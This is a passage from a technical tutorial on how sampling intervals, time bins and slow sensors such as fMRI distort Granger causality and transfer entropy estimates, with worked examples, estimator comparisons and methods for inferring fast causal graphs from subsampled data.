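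Barnett and Seth's delay model is a useful test of this method. Integrating its coherence gives a total rate of exactly 1/24, which matches the value found earlier, as it should when all the dependence runs one way. But the flat range is hard to find. Although coherence above 500 Hz contributes only about 4 per cent of the integral, GC per millisecond is already 9 per cent below the true rate at a sampling interval of 1 ms and 18 per cent below at 2 ms. An analyst would have to extrapolate the curve to an interval of zero rather than read the rate from a flat range.

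Subtracting p/n also matters much more in a short recording. With one second of data sampled every 1 ms, the correction is 30/1,000, or 0.030, compared with a true GC of 0.038.

Zhou and colleagues recommend very short intervals, whereas Barnett and Seth warn against them. Their recommendations differ because of the purpose of the analysis and the amount of data. Zhou and colleagues wanted to estimate a rate without distortion, and their 1,000 seconds of simulated data were enough to fit the extra lags that short intervals require. With a few seconds of real data, an analyst may have to accept a somewhat distorted GC to have a reasonable chance of detecting the link.

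### False flow from a continuous process

According to Barnett and Seth, Comte and Renault also found that sampling a continuous process can in general create flow that the process itself lacks, but not when the two processes together form an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. A sampled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is a first-order VAR, so the Aᵐ rule for skip sampling and its exception for chains of three processes still apply, with e^(AΔ) in place of Aᵐ.

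Barnett and Seth add that Comte and Renault's work on more complicated equations "would appear to imply" that false flow can't arise between any two single series. In their own model, Barnett and Seth found no flow from x to y at any interval, even with correlated noise. This seems consistent with the claim, but y in that model is first-order on its own, which already rules out false flow under skip sampling.

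The broader claim does not hold. Suppose a process depends on its own value 10 ms earlier and drives a second process that does not influence it. If the analyst records both every 20 ms, the second series contains traces of the first process's unrecorded values, so the second process appears to drive the first, as in the earlier late-copying example. The two simulated neurons, whose equations are non-linear, also produced false flow with only two series.

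Zhou and colleagues explain the false flow between the neurons in the same way. As the sampling interval shrinks, this kind of false flow should fall to zero even when divided by the interval, while the flow per unit of time from a real link stays positive.

McCrorie and Chambers instead recommend fitting a continuous-time model to the slowly sampled data. Barnett and Seth reject this for systems with delays, like the ones they study, because they know of no workable way to estimate such a model from sampled data. For brain signals, the remaining option is to try several sampling intervals.

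### Sweeping the interval

Analyzing a signal at a single interval can miss a strong link, as at 24 ms in the delay model, and the result would show no sign of the problem. Barnett and Seth, as well as Zhou and colleagues, therefore recommend testing a range of intervals. The following procedure combines their advice with the results above.

1. **Write down the plausible delays first**, from anatomy, physics or earlier experiments, along with any strong rhythms in the signals. If the shortest recorded interval is already longer than every plausible delay, a sweep can only show how much worse things get.
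2. **Make the slower records by skip sampling.** Many resampling routines smooth the signal before thinning it out, which is a form of averaging and can create false flow of its own.
3. **Cover the same span of time at every interval.** If the longest plausible delay is 30 ms, the regression needs about 30 lags at 1 ms and 3 at 10 ms. With a fixed number of lags, the sweep would change how far back the regression can see as well as how often it looks.
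4. **Calculate GC in both directions**, subtract p/n, and record the zero-lag correlation.
5. **Plot GC per step and GC per unit of time.** For a real link, GC per step should rise from zero in proportion to the interval, and GC per unit of time should approach a positive value at the short end. A flow that appears only at longer intervals, with a rate near zero at the short end, is probably false. In a short recording, though, it could also be a real link that the extra lags have hidden.
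6. **Compare the dips and peaks with the list from step 1.** A dip between half a known delay and the full delay, followed by a recovery just beyond it, fits a delayed link. Dips at regular spacing suggest a rhythm in the signals. If the curve falls away before the shortest plausible delay, the analyst should suspect that the link is not the one they had in mind.
7. **Report the whole curve**, including the intervals at which the flow vanished or changed direction.

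An analyst who sweeps through twenty intervals and reports the most significant result has much more than a 5 per cent chance of finding a link that isn't there. It is safest to choose the interval on one part of the recording and test for the link on another. If there is too little data for that, the analyst can fix the interval beforehand from the known delays and use the sweep only to check whether the result depends on the interval.

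This procedure doesn't work for records that have no regular sampling interval to vary, such as the firing times of a neuron. Measuring [the information flow between such events](#) requires a rate defined without a time step.

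## Measuring information flow between events without a time step

Nerve spikes, share trades, messages and an AI agent's calls to its tools are events that occur at irregular times. There is no signal to sample between them, so the record is a list of times. Analysts usually turn the list into a regular series by dividing time into bins and marking each bin 1 if it contains an event and 0 if it doesn't. The bin width then acts as the sampling interval and can distort the result in the same ways. Analysts can also define and estimate TE from the event times themselves.

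### What bins lose

*Transfer entropy in continuous time* (Spinney, Prokopenko and Lizier, 2017) describes a pair of neurons in which the source fires at random and the target can fire only within a short window after a source spike. As a constructed example, suppose the source fires about once a second, the window lasts 10 ms, and the target fires in half of the windows. Neither neuron can fire again within 10 ms of its own last spike.

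With 20 ms bins, 78 per cent of the target's spikes fall in the same bin as the source spike that triggered them. Transfer entropy uses only earlier bins, so it leaves out this part of the link, which appears as zero-lag correlation instead.

With 1 ms bins, only 7 per cent of the target's spikes share a bin with their trigger. But about 999 in 1,000 source bins are now empty, and covering the window takes ten bins of history for each neuron. Adding the target's present bin makes 21 bins, which allow 2²¹ possible patterns, or about 2 million, and the analyst has to estimate how often each occurs. Real neurons can depend on much older spikes. Spinney and colleagues calculate that 200 ms of history for each neuron, in 1 ms bins, gives 2⁴⁰¹ patterns, a number with 121 digits.

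In practice, analysts shorten the history or widen the bins. *Information flow in cultured neuronal networks by transfer entropy*, published in July 2026, uses 1 ms bins and one bin of history, so it can directly detect only influences that arrive within 2 ms. *Modular architecture confers robustness to damage and facilitates recovery*, from 2025, uses 20 ms bins and two bins of history, which allows delays of up to 60 ms but groups the short ones together. TE values from the two studies are not comparable, even though both describe networks of neurons.

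### A rate based on the target's events

The alternative starts from the target's event rate, which is the probability of an event in the next instant divided by the length of that instant. This rate depends on what the analyst knows. Let λ_own be the target's rate given its own history, and λ_both its rate given the histories of both target and source. Spinney and colleagues show that, for a stationary process recorded over a long time T,

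TE rate = (1/T) × the sum, over all target events, of ln(λ_both / λ_own).

Each rate is the value just before the event. The formula has no time bins, and the analyst evaluates it only at the target's events.

In the two-neuron example, λ_both is zero outside the windows. Inside a window it is 69.3 per second until the target fires, because a constant rate of ln 2 per 10 ms gives a 50 per cent chance of firing in that time. Given only the target's history, the rate is nearly always about 0.5 per second. Each target spike therefore contributes ln(69.3/0.5) = 4.93 nats, and at one spike every two seconds, the TE rate is 2.47 nats per second. This calculation assumes that source spikes are rare and is accurate to about 2 per cent here.

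The table compares this rate with the same neurons' exact binned TE divided by the bin width. None of the differences come from limited data.

| Bin width | Bins of history for each neuron | TE (nats per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 ms | 1 | 0.79 |
| 5 ms | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 ms | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 ms | 10 | 2.2 |
| No bins | – | 2.5 |

With one bin of history, even the best bin width in the table recovers less than half of the flow. The results at 20 ms and 1 ms are nearly equal. At 20 ms, most triggers fall in the same bin as their effects, whereas at 1 ms the single bin of history is too short to contain most of the triggers.

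### What happens between events

Periods when the target is silent also carry information. If the source has just fired and the target does not respond, knowing about the source has made the prediction worse. For a single stretch of recording, Spinney and colleagues therefore add the integral of λ_own − λ_both over time to the sum over target events.

In the example, a window without a target spike subtracts 0.69 nats. If the target fires, the wait before its spike subtracts 0.31 nats on average. The mean loss is therefore 0.5 nats per window, or 0.5 nats per second. Outside the windows, the target's own history would allow spikes at a rate of 0.5 per second, but the source's record rules them out. This adds 0.5 nats per second, which cancels the loss.

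They cancel in general because λ_own and λ_both have the same average, the target's overall event rate. Silence can therefore contribute a lot in one stretch of data but add nothing to the long-run TE rate. *Exact computation of Transfer Entropy with Path Weight Sampling* (2024) uses this cancellation to calculate TE for systems with known equations, and *Collective is different* (2025) uses it in a continuous-time model of pattern formation.

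The cancellation depends on having the right rates. If a fitted model makes λ_both twice as large as it should be at all times, the sum over target events rises by 0.69 nats per event, and the error looks like extra information flow. The integral would subtract 1 nat per event, so an analyst who fits event rates directly can catch the error by calculating both terms and checking that the integral is close to zero.

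### When the rate is finite

Binned TE approaches the continuous-time value only if the history covers a fixed span of time, so narrower bins require a history with more bins. With a single bin of history, TE in the example falls to 0.03 nats per second at a bin width of 0.1 ms and continues towards zero as the bins narrow. The analyst also has to divide TE by the bin width, a step that Spinney and colleagues say researchers have generally overlooked.

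Cooper and Edgar (2019), in *A Development of Continuous-Time Transfer Entropy*, show that as the bins shrink, the summed binned TE converges to the continuous-time TE if and only if the latter is finite. They assume that the source's history never makes possible something that the target's own history rules out, that the information gained over the interval stays below a fixed limit as the bins shrink, and that some technical conditions hold.

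The transfer entropy (TE) rate is infinite if the source determines the exact time of a target event that the target's own history leaves uncertain. For instance, if a target always fires exactly 2 ms after its source, the source's record identifies one instant in a continuous range. In the two-neuron example, shortening the window from 10 ms to 1 ms adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the TE per target spike, which grows without limit as the window shrinks further. Spinney and colleagues report that the rate also diverges as the target becomes certain to fire. In their model, this happens because the target then fires almost immediately. If a target is certain to fire but at an unpredictable time within the window, the TE rate is finite.

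In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) prove a similar result for discrete steps. TE is infinite if the source and the target's present value together determine the target's next value exactly, but the target's present value alone leaves a continuous range of possibilities. Published estimates are finite because they come from limited data, and Bian and Bollt argue that such calculations in effect divide the values into cells.

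The result then depends on the size of the cells. One of Bian and Bollt's examples multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by d and keeps only the fractional part. With 300 cells, the information between the old and new values is ln(300/d), which is 5.0 nats for d = 2 and 3.4 nats for d = 10. Finer cells increase both figures without limit, but the difference between them remains 1.6 nats. Bian and Bollt conjecture that such comparisons work more generally. Adding noise also makes the result finite, but in this example the result depends only on the size of the noise and not on d. For events with very precise timing, TE rates are therefore comparable only between records with the same timestamp precision.

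### Estimating the rate from intervals

The TE formula needs two event rates that the analyst doesn't know. Shorten, Spinney and Lizier (2021), in *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains*, use Bayes' rule to avoid estimating them directly. If a given history is k times as common before events as at other times, an event is k times as likely as usual after that history.

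In the two-neuron example, every target spike occurs while a window is open and the target has not yet fired in it. These conditions hold only 0.72 per cent of the time. The ratio is 1/0.0072, or about 139, the same as 69.3/0.5.

The estimator makes this comparison with real data as follows:

1. **Describe each history by intervals.** The first number is the time since the latest event, the second is the interval between that event and the one before it, and so on. The analyst chooses how many intervals to use for the target, the source and any other processes to condition on. A few numbers can then cover a long period without losing precise timing.
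2. **Collect histories at target events.** These show what usually precedes an event.
3. **Collect histories at other times.** The analyst places sample points along the recording, at random or at regular spacing, without regard to when the target fires. These show how common each history is in general.
4. **Find nearest neighbours.** For each target event, find the distance to the k-th most similar history in each of the two collections. Use the larger distance as a search radius in both, and count the histories within it. More neighbours within a given distance mean a more common kind of history. Leave out any neighbour whose history overlaps in time with the one under examination, because the two are not independent.
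5. **Repeat without the source's intervals**, which gives the same comparison for the target's history alone.
6. **Combine the results.** Average the logarithm of the ratio between the two comparisons over all target events, with a correction for the neighbour counts, and multiply by the target's average event rate.

A significance test requires surrogate data in which the true TE is zero. The usual method shifts the source's events in time, but this also removes any relation between the source and a common driver. A source that only shares a driver with the target can then appear to have significant flow to it.

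To create each surrogate, Shorten and colleagues keep the target and other conditioning histories at each event and replace only the source's history. They take the replacement from a sample time when the target and conditioning histories were similar. The surrogates therefore preserve the source's relation to the driver but remove any extra relation to the target's events. The p-value is the proportion of surrogates with a larger transfer entropy than the original data.

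### How it compares with binned estimates

Shorten and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated data against a standard method that divides time into bins and counts patterns of zeros and ones. In the first test where the source influenced the target, the target's event rate rose from 0.5 to about 5.5 and fell back within one time unit of the latest source event. The true TE was 0.508 nats per time unit. With bins of 0.2 time units, the binned estimate settled at about half that value, and with bins of 0.1 it had not settled after a million target events. Their continuous-time estimate came close to the true value when it used two or three target intervals, and was slightly too high with one.

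They then simulated two processes that copied a nearly periodic driver, one after a delay of 0.25 time units and the other after 0.5, each with some random variation. The earlier copy predicts the later one, but adds nothing once the driver's history is known. The binned method still found a significant link between the copies in all ten runs. Replacing its time-shifted surrogates with ones that preserved the relation to the driver did not remove this false link, so the bins were at least partly responsible. The link probably appears because binning hides the driver's exact event times and the earlier copy supplies some of the missing information, as a delayed copy did with summed data. The continuous-time method gave p-values consistent with no link.

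A third test checked whether each method could detect if one more source was connected to a neuron with 6, 12 or 18 known inputs. With at least 1,000 target spikes, the binned method reported a connection in all 30 runs without one. The new method kept false positives at the intended rate. With about 10,000 target spikes, it could tell real connections from absent ones when there were 6 or 12 other inputs, but with 18 it missed more than half of the inhibitory connections.

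The last test simulated a three-neuron circuit, based on one in crustaceans, that fires in very regular bursts of spikes. In all nine runs, the binned method wrongly detected the one connection the circuit lacks. The continuous-time method produced no false positives and missed a real connection only twice.

These results are strong evidence against counting long binary patterns, but weaker evidence against bins in general, because an analyst can instead fit a model of the event rate to binned data. Tsur and colleagues describe such an estimator for directed information, which uses 1 ms bins and a limited history. It avoids counting every pattern, but it relies on the model being right. The continuous-time estimator also has less to offer when the recording is slow. Shorten and colleagues give the example of calcium imaging, which usually takes only 1 to 10 readings per second.

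### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons using a continuous-time estimator*, extend the method to whole networks. For each target, their procedure adds the source with the highest TE, conditions on it, and repeats until no other source is significant. They tested it on simulated networks of 50 neurons, each with five inputs. At low synchrony, with 3,000 spikes per target, it found nearly all the connections and almost no false ones. When the neurons fired more synchronously, it missed more inhibitory connections, because an inhibitory source then tends to fire at about the same time as its target.

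Shorten, Priesemann and their co-authors also fitted generalised linear models, which predict binned spikes from a weighted history. These models detected more of the real connections when there were few spikes, but produced many more false positives. In the most synchronous networks, they classified almost half of all possible connections as real, even though the researchers had tuned them using the true network. These results make a stronger case against bins than the 2021 tests did, but they still come from simulations in which every neuron was recorded.

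*Homophilic wiring principles underpin neuronal network topology in vitro* (2025) applies the 2021 estimator to neuron cultures, using four target intervals, two source intervals and 100 surrogates per pair. *Synaptic Classification via Spike-Triggered Extrapolation* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It subtracts the target's baseline chance of firing from its chance of firing in a short window after a source spike, then divides by the window length so that the result does not vanish as the window shrinks. This measures a change in firing rate rather than an amount of information, so its sign can distinguish excitation from inhibition, which TE cannot do.

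Two other new estimators are designed for regular time series, so an analyst would have to bin events before using them. *TENDE* (2025) estimates TE with a diffusion model, a type of neural network trained to remove noise from data, and *ATEMPO* (2026) estimates TE at each lag and over time. *Diagrammatic expansion for the mutual-information rate in the realm of limited statistics* (2025) estimates how much information a neuron's spikes share with a stimulus per unit of time, but that quantity has no direction.

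### Nats per second or nats per event

The TE rate is in nats per second. Dividing it by the target's average event rate gives nats per target event. Both depend on activity levels, as the two-neuron example shows when the source fires less often but the connection stays the same:

| Source spikes per second | TE, nats per second | TE, nats per target spike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 4.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 7.23 |

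The target still responds to half of the source's spikes within the same 10 ms, but nats per second fall by a factor of nearly seven and nats per spike rise by almost half. The connection could therefore look weaker by the first measure and stronger by the second. The target spikes are rarer, which makes each one more surprising to someone who cannot see the source.

The choice of unit can also change which direction has the larger flow, because the target is different in each direction. Suppose neuron A fires once a second and neuron B fires 20 times a second, and TE is 4 nats per second from A to B and 2 from B to A. Dividing by the target's firing rate gives 0.2 nats per event from A to B and 2 from B to A, so the larger flow is now from B to A. Nats per second measure the total flow, and nats per event measure how informative the source is about a typical target event. Neither unit alone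 shows how often target events occur.

Activity also affects the estimate by changing how much time a history covers. A history of two intervals might cover several seconds in a quiet neuron but only a few milliseconds in a busy one. When activity levels differ, an analyst should therefore report both units along with the event rates, and check that the histories cover similar spans of time.

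## Slow sensors and slow sampling in brain imaging

Spike recordings time each event precisely, but most studies of the living human brain rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which is far slower. The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, blood flow to the region increases. The signal peaks about five seconds after the activity, then often falls below its starting level for a while. This curve is the haemodynamic response function, called the "blood response" below.

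Barnett and Seth give typical recording intervals of 0.5 to 3 seconds and delays between neurons of 10 to 50 milliseconds. The blood response spreads each neural event over many seconds, and the scanner then skip-samples the result. These two distortions affect GC differently, and correcting one does not correct the other.

### What a sluggish sensor does on its own

A constructed example separates the two. Take the copying system without memory, in which the target repeats independent source values s(t) one step late with added noise. Record the target directly, but record the source through a sensor that responds slowly:

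S(t) = s(t) + 1.8s(t−1) + 2.43s(t−2) + …

The weight on the value from k steps ago is (k + 1) × 0.9ᵏ, so the response to each event peaks eight or nine steps late. The target's record now seems to lead the source's by a wide margin. Yet three readings are enough to recover the source exactly:

s(t) = S(t) − 1.8S(t−1) + 0.81S(t−2).

A filter like this is called minimum-phase. Its output depends only on present and past inputs, and an analyst can recover the input using only present and past outputs, with any error dying away over time.

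Such a filter leaves one-step GC unchanged. The past readings contain the same information as the past source values, so they predict equally well. If the filter is on the target, the next reading is the target's next value times a constant, plus terms that the past already determines. This multiplies both error variances by the square of the constant, which cancels in their ratio. Each series can have its own filter, so one region can peak much later than another without affecting GC.

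A sensor response that starts late has a different effect from one that only peaks late. If the sensor records each source value two steps late, the latest source values show up in the target's record before they show up in the source's. GC then runs entirely from target to source. In a related example from Solo, two series are correlated only at zero lag, and delaying one of them by a step turns this correlation into directed flow.

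An initial dip also breaks the condition. Suppose the reading first moves the wrong way, by half as much as it later moves the right way: S(t) = −0.5s(t) + s(t−1). Solving for s(t) gives s(t) = 2s(t−1) − 2S(t), so any error in the previous value doubles at each step. If a dip of the same relative size comes after the peak instead, S(t) = s(t) − 0.5s(t−1), the error halves at each step and the dip does not distort GC.

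| Source's sensor | Readings kept | GC, source to target | GC, target to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | All | 0.693 | 0 |
| Late peak | All | 0.693 | 0 |
| Two steps late | All | 0 | 0.693 |
| Initial dip | All | 0.223 | 0.163 |
| Direct | Every second | 0 | 0 |
| Late peak | Every second | 0 | 0.016 |

Solo proved the general rule that minimum-phase filters leave GC unchanged for prediction one step ahead. Other filters also leave it unchanged if their non-minimum-phase part is identical in both series. If both sensors in the example had the same initial dip, GC would again be 0.693 in one direction and zero in the other. At longer horizons, even a minimum-phase filter can change the size of a real GC, though it can't create a false one.

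### What skip sampling adds

The last row of the table combines a harmless sensor with skip sampling. The recovery formula needs consecutive readings, but skip sampling removes half of them, so the analyst can no longer separate the latest source value from the one before it. The target's record contains a noisy copy of that earlier value, so the target appears to drive the source, as in the late-copying example.

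Neither distortion alone creates this false flow. The flow is small, with a GC of 0.016, but it is the only directed flow left, and it runs in the wrong direction.

Researchers often cite Seth, Chorley and Barnett (2013) in defence of GC in fMRI. Seth and colleagues showed, in theory and in a range of simulations, that GC inferences are robust to many changes in the blood response, including its time to peak. But according to Barnett and Seth, the same work also showed that slow fMRI sampling can severely degrade the inferences.

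*Brain resting-state networks in adolescents with high-functioning autism*, for example, cites the 2013 work as proof that its method is robust to changes in the blood response. The autism study recorded every 2 seconds. It acknowledges that this interval is much longer than the delays between neurons, but treats the limitation as unimportant because it examines differences in GC rather than the true pattern of links.

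### Is the blood response minimum-phase?

Barnett and Seth (2011) gave the theoretical defence in *Behaviour of Granger causality under filtering*. They later acknowledged that they had overlooked the requirement for a stable inverse, which Solo had pointed out to them. This left open whether the blood response has a stable inverse.

Solo tested a standard motor cortex response curve, which peaks at about 5.5 seconds and then undershoots. The test uses the filter's zeros, the values at which its transfer function equals zero. One zero was in the region where the filter's inverse is unstable, so Solo concluded that the response is not minimum-phase.

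Novelli, Barnett and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Minimum-phase property of the hemodynamic response function, and implications for Granger Causality*. They replaced the non-linear equations in models of blood flow and oxygenation with linear approximations, and looked for zeros that would make the inverse unstable.

- The standard curve in SPM12, a widely used software package, passed at its default settings and at all the others they tried.
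- The 2007 model by Stephan and colleagues passes only if one parameter exceeds 1.27. This is the ratio of the signal from inside blood vessels to the signal from outside them. Novelli and colleagues consider such values plausible, but the default prior value is 1, which fails.
- The 2015 model by Havlicek and colleagues passes over a wide range of values, including its defaults.
- They also cite earlier work showing that a model by Aquino and colleagues passes for all parameter values.

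The failures occur where the models produce an initial dip in the signal, and researchers still disagree about whether real blood responses have one.

At the default value of 1, the part that causes the failure acts on slow fluctuations roughly like a pure delay of 0.14 seconds, according to the formula that Novelli and colleagues give. The delay cancels if every region shares it, but if one region has it and another doesn't, the difference is about three times the longest of the typical neural delays, which is enough to reverse an apparent direction.

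Much of the dispute seems to come from the difference between continuous and discrete time. Solo's curve passes the continuous-time test that Novelli and colleagues used. But sampling it once per second gives first three non-zero values of about 0.012, 0.153 and 0.468. Because the second is thirteen times the first, working backwards from the readings magnifies any error, and the discrete version fails. A slow, smooth rise is enough to cause this, even without an initial dip.

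So Solo's result doesn't show that the underlying curve lacks a stable inverse. A minimum-phase response prevents false positives only if sampling is fast enough for its inverse to be used, so the result of Novelli and colleagues doesn't rule them out in readings taken every second or two. They acknowledge that slow sampling may still introduce spurious GC. The journal version, published under the same title by Novelli, Barnett and colleagues (2025), studies three biophysical models and presents the problem as one of false positives.

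### Does GC in fMRI follow neural GC?

According to Solo, subsampled data can't provide accurate GC values. Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013), in *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, set an easier target, which is for fMRI-level GC to rise when neural GC rises. That may be enough for neuroscientists, who often compare two conditions, such as paying attention and not paying attention.

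Wen and colleagues simulated two first-order processes in steps of 50 milliseconds, each with a coefficient of 0.8 on its own previous value. In each of 100 experiments, they varied the coupling strength, passed both signals through the same standard blood response, kept one value every 2 seconds and added 20 per cent noise. They checked whether the Granger causality (GC) in the simulated scans had a significant rank correlation with the neural GC at the 1 per cent level.

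| Simulation | Correlated in the same direction | Correlated in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| One-way coupling | 95% | 1% |
| Two-way coupling | 50% | 0.5% |
| Two-way, blood responses differ in timing | 27.5% | 8% |
| The same, after correcting the timing | 37% | 2% |

In the last two rows, the timing differences had a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds. The correction assumes that the analyst can measure each region's delay.

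The one-way result is better than the earlier sections suggest. Successive readings are 40 steps apart, and without the blood response, GC at that interval would be below 0.00001 for any coupling in the simulation. The blood response spreads each neural event over several readings, so some of the lagged relation remains detectable. A slow sensor can therefore preserve information that slow sampling of the original signal would lose.

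The simulation also favours GC in two ways. The main tests give both regions the same blood response, which is harmless before sampling under Solo's exemption. Each process also has memory, so the source's effect on the target arrives after 250 milliseconds on average, well above the 10 to 50 milliseconds typical of neurons.

The argument that differences in GC are safe to interpret holds only if the blood response, the noise and each region's own persistence stay the same. Wen and colleagues changed only the coupling, but Novelli and colleagues note that vascular changes are prominent in ageing and in neurodegenerative and psychiatric disease. A difference in GC between patients and controls could therefore come from differences in their blood vessels.

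Other simulations show how much the result depends on the neural delay. *Spatio-temporal Granger causality* (2012) describes work from 2011 that detected over 80 per cent of links even when the target had the faster blood response, provided the neural delay was above 1 second, which is at least twenty times the typical delay between neurons. In the 2012 paper's own simulations, correct detections fell and false ones rose as the difference in blood responses grew in the direction opposite to the neural delay.

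### Scanning ten times a second

Faster scanning directly addresses the sampling problem. In *Increasing fMRI Sampling Rate Improves Granger Causality Estimates*, Lin, Ahveninen and colleagues (2014) scanned the whole brain every 0.1 seconds while 23 volunteers pressed a button when they saw a flickering pattern. The team used net GC to test for the flow they expected from the visual cortex towards the motor cortex, then downsampled the same data to longer intervals. The table gives p-values for two of the expected links, with the left hemisphere first.

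| Interval | Visual to parietal | Visual to motor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | < 0.001; 0.006 | < 0.001; 0.003 |
| 0.5 s | 0.027; 0.573 | 0.076; 0.541 |
| 1 s | 0.377; 0.542 | 0.206; 0.381 |
| 2 s | 0.744; 0.280 | 0.668; 0.356 |

At sampling intervals of 1 and 2 seconds, net flow was not significant between any two of the five regions. Net flow from visual to motor cortex was also not significant in a separate conventional scan of 13 people, with readings every 2 seconds.

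The experiment shows that the sampling interval can determine whether an analysis of real data finds anything. It is weaker evidence that the flow found with 0.1-second sampling was neural. The blood signal began about 0.6 seconds later in the motor cortex than in the visual cortex and peaked 0.7 to 0.9 seconds later, but the volunteers pressed the button in under 0.4 seconds on average. Some of the lag may therefore come from blood vessels, which would produce the expected direction even without neural flow. The flickering pattern also activated every region, and with 0.1-second sampling the ordinary GC was significant in both directions between every pair of regions.

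Thinning also reduced each run from 2,400 readings to 120. Lin and colleagues tried to correct for this by interpolating the slow records back to their original length, and still found nothing significant at the 2-second sampling interval. But interpolation adds no information, so this control can't separate the effect of coarser timing from the effect of having fewer readings. A better comparison would use a slow recording twenty times as long, which would mean more than five hours of scanning instead of their 16-minute sessions.

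### Removing the blood response first

An analyst can also try to recover the neural signal by undoing the blood response, which is called deconvolution, and then compute GC on the result. This is easier in task experiments because the timing of the task indicates when neurons should respond. In a resting brain, both the neural signal and the blood response are unknown. *A blind deconvolution approach to recover effective connectivity brain networks* (2012) proposed estimating the blood response from the resting data. *Learned Hemodynamic Coupling Inference in Resting-State Functional MRI* (2026) still describes this estimation as challenging, and says many methods avoid it by assuming one known response for the whole brain.

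Correcting perfectly for each region's response would not solve the sampling problem. *Variational Bayesian causal connectivity analysis for fMRI* reports simulations in which the analyst knew each region's true response. Differences between the regions' responses then did no harm, but the method could still infer the reverse of the true direction after downsampling, as Deshpande and colleagues, among others, had reported for standard GC. *The impact of hemodynamic variability and signal mixing* comes to a similar conclusion for a neural delay of 50 milliseconds and readings every 0.7 seconds. Even after perfect deconvolution, variation in neural activity itself limits how accurate any method based on time lags can be.

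### Checks for any slow sensor

The same two distortions occur, and the same checks apply, whenever a sensor lags behind what it measures, as with a thermometer in a thick casing or calcium imaging of neurons.

1. Describe the sensor and the recording interval separately. For each channel, write down when a reading first responds to an event, when it peaks and how often the instrument records it, then compare these times with the shortest plausible delay in the system.
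2. Look for late starts and initial dips that differ between channels. If the difference is as long as the delay under study, the data can't settle the direction. A late peak matters less, but only when recording is fast.
3. Measure each channel's response with a known input if possible. Where it isn't, the data may still give a rough ranking. *Resting-state fMRI signals contain spectral signatures of local hemodynamic response timing* found that the frequency content of resting scans differs between places with fast and slow blood responses.
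4. Avoid interpolation and smoothing that use later readings. They put information from the future into the past that the regression uses.
5. Simulate the whole chain. Start with pairs of processes that have no link, a link one way and a link the other way, then add the sensor responses, plausible differences between them, the recording interval and the noise. Run the planned test on the results, and report how often it finds a false link or the wrong direction.
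6. Compare the flows with the physical layout of the measuring system. *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy* found that the sources and sinks of GC in real scans follow arteries and veins, so a map of apparent neural influence can be partly a map of blood supply.

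## Recovering fast causal links from slow measurements

An analyst who knows a fast system can calculate what slow measurements of it will look like. Usually, though, the analyst has only the slow measurements and wants to infer the fast causal links from them. Sometimes only one set of links fits the measurements, but often several do, and these can differ in which variable influences which.

### From a fast graph to a slow one

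It is simplest to start with which links exist and leave their strength aside. In the fast graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X affects Y one step later, and an arrow from a variable to itself means that it has memory. Hyttinen and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, give two rules for the slow graph that remains after skip sampling:

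- The slow graph has an arrow from X to Y if the fast graph has a route of exactly m arrows from X to Y. A route may visit the same variable more than once.
- The slow graph has a two-headed link between X and Y if some variable reaches both by routes of equal length, shorter than m. That variable's value in a skipped step is then an unrecorded common cause.

In data, an arrow corresponds to directed flow after conditioning on the last recorded values of all the other variables, and a two-headed link corresponds to zero-lag correlation. The first rule is a version of the Aᵐ rule that gives only which entries are nonzero, not their values. Both rules assume that the fast system is first-order, that every influence takes at least one step, that effects along different routes do not cancel, and that the data include every common cause. They do not cover averaged data, in which even a first-order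 system depends on older values.

In a chain where X acts on Y, Y acts on Z, and no variable depends on its own past, the only two-arrow path runs from X to Z. At m = 2, the slow graph therefore shows X acting on Z and leaves Y unconnected, even though X affects Z only through Y. At m = 3, the slow graph has no arrows.

If every variable has memory, the slow graph has arrows from X to Y, from Y to Z and from X to Z at every m above 1, whether or not X also acts on Z directly. At m = 2 the two-headed links still distinguish the two cases, because X can affect Z within the single skipped step only through a direct link. At m = 3 the skipped steps are enough for X to affect Z through Y, and the two slow graphs are identical. The analyst can then be sure that X acts on Y and Y acts on Z, but can't tell whether X also acts on Z directly.

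A loop without memory behaves more strangely:

| m | Slow graph of the loop X → Y → Z → X |
|---|---|
| 1 | X → Y → Z → X |
| 2 | X → Z → Y → X |
| 3 | Each variable acts only on itself |
| 4 | X → Y → Z → X |

At m = 2, the loop appears to run backwards. At m = 3, three fast graphs fit equally well: the loop, the reversed loop and three unconnected variables with memory.

A theorem by Danks and Plis shows that a feedback group, a set of variables that can all reach one another, stays together at every m only if the lengths of its loops have no common divisor above 1. Here the only loop length is 3, so the group splits at some values of m. Giving X memory adds a loop of length 1, which keeps the group together, but from m = 4 onwards every variable then has an arrow to every variable, including itself. By direct count, 139 of the 512 possible fast graphs on three variables give this same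 fully connected slow graph at every m from 5 upwards, so the slow graph cannot show which of them produced it.

### Searching for the fast graph

Danks and Plis showed in 2013 that several fast graphs generally fit the slow measurements, even with unlimited data and a small, known m. At best, such a search can find every graph that fits, a set called an equivalence class.

Checking every fast graph soon becomes impossible, since six variables already allow about 69 billion. In 2015 Plis, Danks and Yang published a search that builds candidates from the slow graph. Each slow arrow must come from a path of m fast arrows, so the search takes one slow arrow at a time and chooses the m − 1 variables along its path. If the fast arrows chosen so far imply a slow arrow that isn't in the data, the search drops that branch, because adding more fast arrows can't remove the slow one. A later version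 called RASL works without knowing m. Abavisani, Calhoun and colleagues (2022) report in *Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning from Undersampled Graphs* that RASL took about 17 hours on one six-variable graph.

Hyttinen and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any fast graph fits a given set of slow arrows is NP-complete for every m above 1, so no known method is quick in all cases. They encoded the two rules as logical constraints for a general-purpose solver. At m = 2, with a tenth of all possible arrows present, the solver handled 65 variables within an hour, compared with 35 for the 2015 search. It can also handle an unknown m within a given range, such as 1 to 5.

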